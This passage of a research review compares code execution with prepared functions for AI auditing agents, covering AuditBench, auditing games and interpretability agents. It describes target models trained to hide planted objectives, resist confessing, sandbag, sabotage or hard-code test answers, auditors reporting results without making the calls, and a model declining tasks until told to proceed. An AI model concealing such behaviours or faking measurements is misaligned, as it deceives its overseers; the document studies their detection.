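In the same year, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported a result in *SWE-agent* that seems to suggest the opposite. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. One agent had only a Linux shell, which runs any command the agent types. The other, SWE-agent, also had commands designed for language models. These included a viewer that shows up to 100 lines of a file at a time, a search that lists at most 50 results, and an editor that rejects changes containing certain errors.

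When both agents used GPT-4 Turbo and had seen a worked demonstration, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks and the shell agent solved 11.0%, a gap of 7 points. Without a demonstration, the shell agent solved 7.3% and SWE-agent solved 9 points more. The gap is 10.7 points if SWE-agent with a demonstration is compared to the shell agent without one.

SWE-agent could still run ordinary shell commands, so this test compared code plus prepared commands with code alone. The result supports giving an auditor good functions, but not taking its code away. It also shows that a badly designed function can make agents perform worse. One version of the search command showed its results one by one, and agents tended to go through all of them until they had used up their budget. They solved 12.0% of the tasks with that command and 15.7% with no search command.

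Later agents did very well with only a shell. The SWE-bench team now compares language models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of 500 tasks this way. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so near the maximum. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues used a different set of tasks, so the 97% isn't directly comparable with their 11%, but purpose-built commands could raise the 97% by at most three percentage points.

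Vals AI also lists results for two models, each run with bash alone and in its developer's own coding agent, which has prepared functions for jobs such as editing files. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% with bash and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT 5.5 solved 82.6% with bash and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. However, the bash runs took about four times as long and cost more than twice as much, so they may have scored higher because the agents did more work. These results are good evidence that strong models can manage without the prepared functions, but weak evidence that they do better without them.

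Smaller models may still need prepared tools. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes a coding agent with a function for reading code by its structure. When the researchers removed this function, the model Qwen3-32B failed 60 of 500 tasks that it had solved before. On those 60 it took 2.5 times as many steps, and in 45 of them it filled its context, the amount of text it can work with at once. GPT-5-mini failed 54 tasks that it had solved before, but it rarely filled its context. These counts leave out any tasks that the models solved only without the function, so the net loss may be smaller. Still, the pattern fits Greenblatt's suggestion that stronger agents need prepared tools less.

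### Fourteen models on the same function calls

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) better isolates the effect of an action's form. Patel, Sen and colleagues ran 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Each model did the tasks once with JSON calls and once with programmatic tool calling in Python. For example, if a task asks for the circumference of one shape and the area of another, the model either makes two JSON calls or writes one short script.

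Code did as well as structured calls or better for 11 of the 14 models. This table gives the percentage of tasks correct for some of them:

| Model | Structured calls | Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
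| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6 | 77.0 | −1.6 |

Three models did so badly that the average fell, even though most models improved. The other 11 averaged 78.0% with structured calls and 82.3% with code. Each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. The two 10.6-point gains are larger than that, but both models' structured-call scores were below that of GPT-4o, a much older model, and their scores with code were slightly above it.

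The three models whose scores collapsed all wrote the characters `\n`, the code for a line break, where the script needed an actual line break. Any script longer than one line then failed with a syntax error, although the instructions had warned against this. Patel and colleagues see a gap between model generations, but age doesn't fully explain the mistake, since the earlier and smaller GPT-5-nano did not make it. The test also ended after one script. An auditing agent would see the error message and could try again, so these scores probably exaggerate how much accuracy such a model would lose in an audit.

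Agents did worse with code on tasks that need several independent calls at once. On the benchmark's two main categories of these parallel tasks, the 14 models scored an average of 14.1 points lower with code. The line-break mistake accounts for part of this gap, which narrows when the three models that made the mistake are excluded.

The result was different in a separate test of 32 tasks that each needed 7 to 48 calls. Thirteen of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with structured calls. GPT-5 rose from 71.9% with structured calls to 96.9% with code, because it started leaving out structured calls once a task needed more than 13. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 structured calls at once without a mistake. At 72 it completed only 75% of the tasks, and at 100 it completed none, while with code it still made every call. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 structured calls, so the limit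 near 70 doesn't apply to all models.

An auditor could avoid such a limit by sending its prompts in batches of 50 if it knew about the limit. Otherwise it might count 100 prompts as tested when some never reached the target.

Patel and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered without making the calls. Some tasks required a summary, such as which three countries on a list have the largest populations. Models often wrote the answer from memory without looking up every country, and the scorer marked it correct.

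In an audit, this could produce a false result that looks like a measurement. An auditor comparing flattery towards experts and non-experts already knows from its training roughly how chat models behave, so it could report a plausible difference after making only some of the 800 requests. Memory works well enough for the populations of countries, but a hidden behaviour often sets the target apart from ordinary models, so an answer based on ordinary models will tend to miss it. The program that runs the auditor should therefore keep its own log of requests to the target, so that researchers can check that all 800 were made.

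The study's main weakness is that its functions only returned the arguments they received. In a task to find the perimeter of a square whose side was a circle's circumference, for example, the model's script had to compute the circumference itself. The scores therefore measure whether a model can write correct calls, but give little evidence of whether it can interpret the results, which is most of an auditor's job.

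### Taking away the prepared functions

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested whether coding agents that can already run code also need prepared functions. Claude Code and Codex attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, three times with each of three sets of tools. The first was each agent's normal set. The second kept bash and some functions for reading and searching files but removed the functions for editing files. The third had a single function that runs Python or bash code.

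Pass rates differed by less than three points across the tool sets, for both agents and both kinds of task. Costs varied much more. The table compares the code-only set with whichever of the other two was cheaper:

| Task | Agent | Pass rate, in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
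| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

Codex saved money on repairs by putting several operations into one script and printing only the output it needed. Claude Code had to write a script for every file change, so it produced about 40% more output tokens. Much of its extra cost came from tasks it failed. On repairs it usually solved with all three tool sets, the code-only set cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

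Lower cost could matter more to an auditor than to a coding agent, because an auditor can spend the savings on more prompts. If a target misbehaves on 1 in 500 prompts and the auditor can afford 500, the auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour. If each prompt cost 24.6% less, the same budget would pay for about 663 prompts, and the chance would rise to about 73%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because acting through code doesn't make the target's replies cheaper.

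The equal pass rates may not carry over to auditors. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that most of Claude Code's file functions have simple equivalents in bash, so an agent that loses them can easily replace them. The scaffolded tools in AuditBench are harder to replace, because an auditor without them would have to devise its own way to generate varied prompts and notice if it worked badly.

All three tool sets let the agent run code, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent gains that ability. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in realistic product scenarios, tests this more directly. It ran models first with only prepared functions, then with code execution added. On tasks where a model always chose to use code, it made far fewer separate function calls, and its score often improved. On tasks where models never used code, cost and performance hardly changed for the models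 with enough such tasks to judge. The option to write code therefore seems to do little harm when an agent doesn't need it.

### Programmatic tool calling as a compromise

Programmatic tool calling offers many of these savings without giving the agent unrestricted code execution. In OpenAI's developer guide *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript that runs in an isolated environment with no direct network access and no general file system. The program can affect the outside world only through functions the developer has enabled. An auditing agent could use loops, conditions and arithmetic, while the developer would keep the tested functions and could still check every call.

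The savings can be large because results don't have to pass through the model. With structured calls, each reply from the target enters the auditor's context, and the model processes that context again on every later turn. If the auditor makes $n$ calls one at a time and each reply is $r$ tokens long, the replies alone add up to about

$$r\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of processing. For 300-token replies, that is about 1.5 million tokens with 100 calls and 96 million with 800. Developers can reduce the price by caching text that the model has already processed, but the replies still fill up the context. A program can collect all 800 replies, have a judge model rate them, and return only the average difference. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes the context used by this kind of design as nearly constant, however complex the task.

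However, programmatic tool calling does not give the auditor any new operations on the target. With Petri's nine functions, an auditor that could write programs could roll a conversation back 400 times and try a different message each time. It still couldn't read the target's activations or retrain the target unless a developer had written a function for that, so it would miss any behaviour that only those operations reveal. The developer could add a shell to the list of functions, which OpenAI allows, but the auditor would then have open code execution within the limits of the shell's sandbox.

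Programs also suit some parts of an audit better than others. OpenAI recommends them when the steps are predictable and code can condense many results into a smaller one. It recommends direct tool calls for "adaptive search or semantic evaluation", where each result should affect what the model does next. The early part of an audit is mostly adaptive search, since the auditor reads a reply, notices something odd and decides what to ask next. Once the auditor has a hypothesis, the steps become predictable, and a program can test it on hundreds of prompts. An auditor could reasonably use direct calls to look for a behaviour and programs to measure it.

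OpenAI's version also keeps no data from one program to the next. An auditor that wanted to analyze the 800 replies differently would have to collect them again unless it had saved them through one of its functions. The replies would still be available in the kind of notebook that Goodfire recommends.

### Why coding results may not predict audits

In software repair, the bug report describes what is wrong, and the agent can usually reproduce the fault, change the code and check whether the fault is gone. An auditing agent is not told what is wrong with the target, or whether anything is wrong at all. If it writes a faulty script, like the flattery comparison that left out the chat template, there may be no failing test to reveal the mistake.

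*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, draws a similar distinction. When an agent uses code to reason, such as in a calculation, running the code often shows directly whether the answer is right. When it uses code to act on an outside environment that it can only partly see, errors may be silent or appear late. Auditing mostly involves the second use. An auditor would easily notice the line-break mistake that did enormous damage in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, because it makes the script stop running.

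Practice may also affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that models do well with code actions partly because their training data included so much code. Today's models have also had a lot of practice repairing software, but probably much less designing experiments on other models. An agent that can find a bug with bash unaided may still benefit from a prepared function that compares two sets of prompts correctly.

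Coding benchmarks could also understate the value of code, because a software repair may need only a few changes, while an audit may need the same comparison on hundreds of prompts. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 benefited from code on this kind of repetitive work. An auditor that already has a good hypothesis will probably benefit more from code than one would expect from the nearly equal pass rates in coding experiments.

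Acting through code may help less when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. A coding agent loses little if its program prints only the failing tests and hides the rest of the output. But suppose an auditor's program rates 800 replies for flattery and returns only the average, and in three of those replies the target recommends the same company's products without being asked. The flattery result would be correct, but the auditor would never see the recommendations. An auditor that read 30 random replies in full would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one.

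## Whether auditors find more hidden behaviours when given more tools

Auditing games give more direct evidence about auditors than coding benchmarks do. Researchers have run several of these games with different sets of tools, but they mostly varied what auditors could look at or which prepared functions auditors had, and rarely whether auditors could write code.

### What human auditors needed

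Samuel Marks and colleagues gave three of their four teams the target's weights and training data. The fourth team could only send the target messages through an online interface, and was the only one to fail. The other three all reached the answer through the training data, which included a small set of documents about flaws in reward models. Their methods included looking for sparse autoencoder features that were very active on those documents, and questioning the target aggressively until its responses revealed what it had learned to hide.

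The one team of the four that failed had only the online interface, which suggests that access to evidence matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access made no difference and the teams were equally skilled, there would be a one in four chance that the team that failed was the one with only the online interface.

Jordan Taylor and colleagues got a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose. The auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone. Sandbagging is especially hard to detect from replies because a wrong answer from a model hiding its ability can look exactly like one from a model that lacks it.

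In December 2025, Anthropic released an open copy of the Marks target, built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods also failed to uncover this copy's objective. A sparse autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited flaws in reward models. But Anthropic did not run an auditing game with this copy, so it doesn't know whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

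### One agent, then many

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the original game to their investigator agent, which could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in a further round of investigation, which raised the rate to 42%.

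Pooling runs more than tripled the detection rate without adding any tools for examining the target. Comparisons between tool sets therefore need to use the same number of runs for each set, or a gain from repetition may be wrongly attributed to the tools.

The 42% is also lower than one might expect. According to Boyer's reading group notes, the pooling agent started from ten random reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right with probability

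$$1-0.87^{10}\approx 0.75$$

Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling agent was often given the right answer and chose another.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning the auditing game. According to Boyer's notes, the best configuration won 44% of the time, and an agent seemed to need at least one of these two aids to win. The researchers used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar target.

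A transcript that Anthropic released shows how much the training data helped. The agent had nine prepared functions for tasks such as sending messages, searching the data and keeping notes, none of which ran code. By turn 30 it suspected that the target had a commercial bias, and it spent much of the next hundred turns cataloguing odd behaviours. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found an invented Oxford study of reward models, which led it to the cause. After another 650 turns, it ended with a vaguer theory, that the target had learned from fabricated material about almost everything, including beekeeping and sewing.

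### More evidence, worse results

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reran the Marks game to test a new interpretability tool, the natural language autoencoder. They used a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. One describes an activation in plain English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

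Auditors with this tool and ordinary chat could find the cause without seeing any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, then read descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The tool mainly helped auditors see what the odd behaviours had in common, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

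Part of the new tool's advantage may come from the scoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to the earlier judge's instructions to credit evidence from inside the model, because they thought the judge scored such evidence too low. They checked the new version against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any combination of tools. In the earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful version may have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, the agents' success with it is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears.

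Auditors that could search only the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first, did better than those that could search all the training data. The invented documents were in the pretraining data, but auditors that also had data from later stages of training mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there. With only the pretraining data, auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the new interpretability tool was nearly a distraction.

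This auditor ran inside Claude Code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied its sources of evidence rather than its ability to write programs.

### Thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a much broader test, with 14 hidden behaviours across 56 targets, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inserting coded messages about AI welfare when the target believes it is generating training data.

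The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some targets on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the targets not to confess. The weaker method trains a target on replies that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger method also uses the target's earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 targets.

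The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system message. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one of these additional tools:

- Prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of the target's reply, which the target then continues.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the target plain text to continue, without any chat format.
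- Scaffolded versions of these three use a second model to write many varied prompts, send them all to the target and return every prompt with its result. The auditor can add a hint about what to try.
- The Petri tool contains summaries and transcripts from Petri audits of the same target. The researchers ran 106 seeds and kept the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts.
- Five white-box tools read or change the target's activations. One of them, honesty steering, adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the target towards honest replies.

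With 16 runs on each of the 56 targets, every configuration had 896 runs. These are the overall detection rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
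| Petri summaries and transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

A March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues gave slightly different figures, including about 37% for ordinary chat, but scaffolded tools performed best in both versions.

Adding a tool often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. The losses of half a point to one point with unscaffolded tools could easily be due to chance, but the 13-point loss with honesty steering is far too large to be explained that way.

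A tool can also improve detection of particular behaviours in ways that the overall rate does not show. With the Petri material, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat. Chat alone was enough to detect behaviours that the target showed in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri may help more with behaviours that take several turns to appear.

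### Easy and hard targets

The target's training mattered about as much as the auditor's tools. The average detection rate across tools was 51.3% on targets that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on targets that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the easier targets, white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for ordinary chat. On the harder targets, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

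Scaffolded text completion had most of its success on targets trained on documents. It detected the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Each of the four kinds of target makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so the average on the other two kinds must have been about

$$\frac{4\times 58.0-86.6-82.6}{2}\approx 31.4$$

percent. A target that learned a behaviour from documents may write something similar when asked to continue plain text, so the tool suits the way researchers planted the behaviour. A benchmark with only conversation-trained targets would have given a much less impressive result.

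Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a real hidden behaviour. They also warn that their results come mainly from one base model, and that narrow fine-tuning may have made all 56 targets unrealistically easy to audit.

### Why useful tools may not help

To measure the tool-to-agent gap, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on a target without an agent. A judge model then decided whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't raise the agent's detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons.

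Agents often don't use a tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed the behaviours of some document-trained targets, but agents with the unscaffolded tool found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, by starting the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway. An opening such as "I'm happy to help" is unlikely to reveal much, whereas "The instruction I never mention is" at least pushes the target away from its usual answers.

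Tools can also distract agents from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent about a third as many test messages to the target as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, the agent used the messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Targets under honesty steering often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating it. On the easiest kind of target, agents did 5 percentage points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

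Third, agents may have the evidence and still not work out what it means. When a problem is impossible to solve, one target writes programs that contain the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder tool gave the agent a good clue by returning features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this behaviour. Another target becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

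Code execution could make it easier to use a tool many times, but the agent would still have to decide to do so. Code execution probably wouldn't stop an agent from mistaking growing enthusiasm for sycophancy. Auditors stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 may have both problems less often, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful scaffolding may matter less for them.

### Two behaviours that tools helped to find

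Sheshadri and colleagues traced how a tool led the agent to the answer for two behaviours. One was opposition to AI regulation, which the agent found in half its runs with the sparse autoencoder. The agent used the features to identify AI policy as a topic to investigate, then asked the target about specific laws until the bias appeared. But it didn't need the autoencoder to find this behaviour. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

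The other was the target that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages as the user and invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as users from several AI companies and compared the replies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the target trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations, both with the weaker concealment training.

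In both cases the agent got the idea for a subject from the tool and confirmed the behaviour through chat. The agent would have missed the second behaviour, even after thousands of requests for feedback, if none of the imaginary users had worked at Anthropic.

### What made scaffolded tools better

Prepared functions produced the largest gains in AuditBench, which supports the case for curated function calls. The unscaffolded tools let the agent use the same basic operations in any way it chose, but its detection rate did not improve. An agent that doesn't call a text-completion function already on its list may not write a program that calls the function 500 times either.

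Supporters of open code execution can reply that a short script, with a second model writing the prompts, could do the same job as a scaffolded tool. The agent gained no new kind of evidence about the target. On this view, the result shows the value of sending many varied prompts, and an auditor with code could do that with any operation, not just the three that a developer chose to scaffold.

The token budget also gave scaffolded tools an advantage, because the 25,000-token limit counted only what the auditor wrote, not what the second model wrote. If an auditor used 200 tokens per tool call, including its reasoning, it could make at most 125 calls. That would allow 125 prompts with an ordinary tool, but 5,000 with a scaffolded tool that sent 40 prompts per call. An auditor that wrote its own bulk-querying script would get much the same advantage.

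AuditBench can't settle this disagreement. It adds tools one at a time, and none of its 13 configurations has open code execution. It doesn't separate the number of prompts from their variety, so the gain might come from either. It also doesn't test agents with all the tools at once. If one unhelpful tool can distract an agent, the agent might do even worse with twelve tools.

### Direct evidence about code

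As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the same auditor on the same language models, once with curated functions and once with open code execution. Later work has used AuditBench for other purposes. *Distill to Detect* (2026), for example, runs the standard AuditBench agent 30 times on each model, before and after applying its method for exposing hidden biases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent and a human working together. The pair identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The study tested a whole audit on fairly easy targets and didn't measure what each tool contributed.

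Two of the other agents that Bricken and colleagues built can be loosely compared. According to Boyer, the evaluation agent, which could write code and had a description of each behaviour, succeeded on 7 of 10. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent, which acted through conversation functions and had no description, also uncovered 7 of 10. The equal scores are very weak evidence about whether writing code helps, because the evaluation agent had to design a test that distinguished two models, while the red-teaming agent had to produce conversations in which a person could spot the problem. According to Boyer's notes, the evaluation agent and a version of the investigator that could only chat both failed on two behaviours, cheating on programming tests and deliberately doing poor research.

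In the closest experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. They planted an unusual relationship in many of the networks. In some, the risk rose sharply once one laboratory value passed a threshold, and in others it rose only when two values were both high (an interaction). They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to describe what each network computed.

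Without code, Astra received the network's weights as text. With code, it could run calculations in a restricted Python environment that contained either the weights and a prediction function or the prediction function alone. These are its results on networks with 3,457 weights:

| What the auditor had | Threshold found | Interaction found |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, brief instructions | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
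| Weights as text, fuller instructions | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code and weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code and predictions only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three runs per cell is a very small sample, but Astra kept succeeding with code on much larger networks. Across all sizes up to 38,401 weights, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs with code, and reported none in 21 runs on networks without one. When it failed without code, it said it could not carry out the numerical sweep it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around one typical patient.

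Access to the weights made no clear difference once Astra could run code, so running code mattered more here than white-box access. But Liu and Yang didn't test curated functions. Without code, Astra couldn't run the network, so the gain combines the effects of writing programs and querying the network. A prepared function that returned predictions for a list of patients might have provided much of the benefit.

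Instructions also had a large effect. In tasks that asked Astra to find or repair a biased prediction, it declined to answer in 17 of 21 runs when it had no tools and a one-sentence instruction, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined in none of 24 runs. As in the Petri experiment by Slater and colleagues, a researcher who changed the tools and the instructions together could easily have overestimated the effect of the tools.

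*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a follow-up by Liu and Yang (2026), comes closer to comparing open code with a prepared tool. They trained eight models on data from a real stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an arbitrary jump in risk. Astra could write code and query the models' predictions, but could not see their weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

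Liu and Yang also wrote a fixed program to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The program needed no language model, but Liu and Yang knew what they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search, although its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. So when people know what kinds of flaw to expect, a prepared tool can do at least as well as an agent that writes its own code. The experiment doesn't show which would do better on an unexpected kind of flaw, where the case for open code execution is strongest.

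Language models are also much harder to search than these medical models. The stroke models take 25 inputs and return one number, so an auditor can change one input at a time and measure the effect exactly. A language model accepts almost any text, and an auditor usually needs a judge to assess its replies. There is also no fixed list of inputs to vary, so an auditor has to think of claiming to work at Anthropic before it can test whether that claim changes the model's behaviour.

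## What happens when agents write their own experiments and attacks

An auditor that can write code can devise its own procedure instead of following one a person prepared. Audits of language models offer little evidence on how well this works. But researchers have compared agents' own procedures with supplied ones in two related fields: interpretability, where agents try to explain what the parts of a model do, and automated red-teaming, where they look for inputs that make a model break its rules.

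### Choosing experiments inside a model

MAIA, an early interpretability agent, wrote Python programs built mostly from prepared functions. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, used it to describe what individual neurons in image models respond to. The prepared functions could find the 15 images in a large collection that most activated a neuron, generate new images from a description, and edit existing images. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could write a program that generated pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, then compare the neuron's response to each.

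MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts who used the same functions. For artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges preferred MAIA's description to the expert's in 53% of comparisons. MAIA did worse when the researchers removed either the real images or the generated ones, and better when they gave it a stronger image generator. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA was limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them, which is a reason to give agents good functions. But MAIA also drew conclusions from too few examples and favoured evidence that fitted its existing hypothesis, so people still had to supervise it.

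MAIA had to put all the code for an experiment inside one function, while its successor, SAIA, can write several blocks of code and reuse results from earlier experiments, much as in a notebook. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists this alongside other changes, including a newer language model, so a better score for SAIA wouldn't show that this flexibility was the cause.

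In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an agent benefits from choosing its own experiments. They studied circuits, groups of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. One circuit, for example, picks the right name to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. They chose six tasks for which human researchers had already published an explanation of each component.

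An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated the components one at a time using four prepared functions. In each round it studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments, often writing new test sentences for them. It made 6,382 function calls, an average of 14.2 per component. For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and had the same model interpret all the results in a single pass.

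The agent did about as well as the single pass, and neither consistently matched the human explanations. This is evidence against the idea that an agent will reach better answers just because it can choose what to investigate next. An agent with open code execution also has to decide which experiments are worth running. This agent could not write code, so the result doesn't show whether code would have helped.

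The comparison may understate the benefit of extra experiments, because both systems could have recalled or guessed much of the answer without them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-choosing circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific components and their published roles. For other tasks, it could often guess a plausible mechanism.

To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed shuffled values into the experimental results for that circuit. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled values exceeded about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply for both systems. Both must have used the evidence to some extent, because shuffling it would not have hurt a system answering only from memory.

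The published explanations could also be wrong. Human researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 new texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that discovered this would lose points for disagreeing with the published answer. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried another measure, which checks whether components that a system groups together can swap weights without changing the model's behaviour much. On average, the agent's groupings scored higher than the single pass's on two tasks and lower on three, so the agent had no clear advantage on this measure either.

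### Writing the experiments in Python

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory problem by using 84 small artificial models that do tasks such as counting and sorting. The models come from short programs, so the researchers know what each of the 163 components does.

The HyVE agent follows a fixed sequence of steps, using a library of prepared functions or writing and running its own Python. It first examines a component's activity and proposes a role for it. Then it designs an intervention to test the proposal, such as replacing the component's output with its output on a different input and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three rounds.

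Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. This table uses five broad role categories, such as components that combine information. Human raters scored the test plans for a small subset of the circuits.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role category | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
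| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Scores on the role categories overstate how well the agents did, because an agent that always guessed the most common category would be right 44% of the time. When the agents had to describe in words what a component did, even the best averaged only 0.59 out of 1.

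The three stronger models rarely proposed a role that their observations didn't support, but they had more trouble testing the roles they proposed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis. Common mistakes included arrays of the wrong shape, incorrect calls to library functions and miscounted token positions, all of which stopped the code with an error. The figures don't measure how often code ran without an error but tested the wrong thing.

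Prepared functions could prevent many of these errors, and Khan and colleagues suggest giving the agent a more constrained library. They also found that the prescribed steps helped. Without the testing stage, accuracy on the whole task fell by 14 points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen.

The researchers then compared HyVE with Claude Code working without any prescribed steps. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could write any Python code. On a subset of 31 circuits, each described the overall task correctly about 77% of the time. HyVE explained individual components better, and 94% of its code ran without error, compared with 69% for Claude Code.

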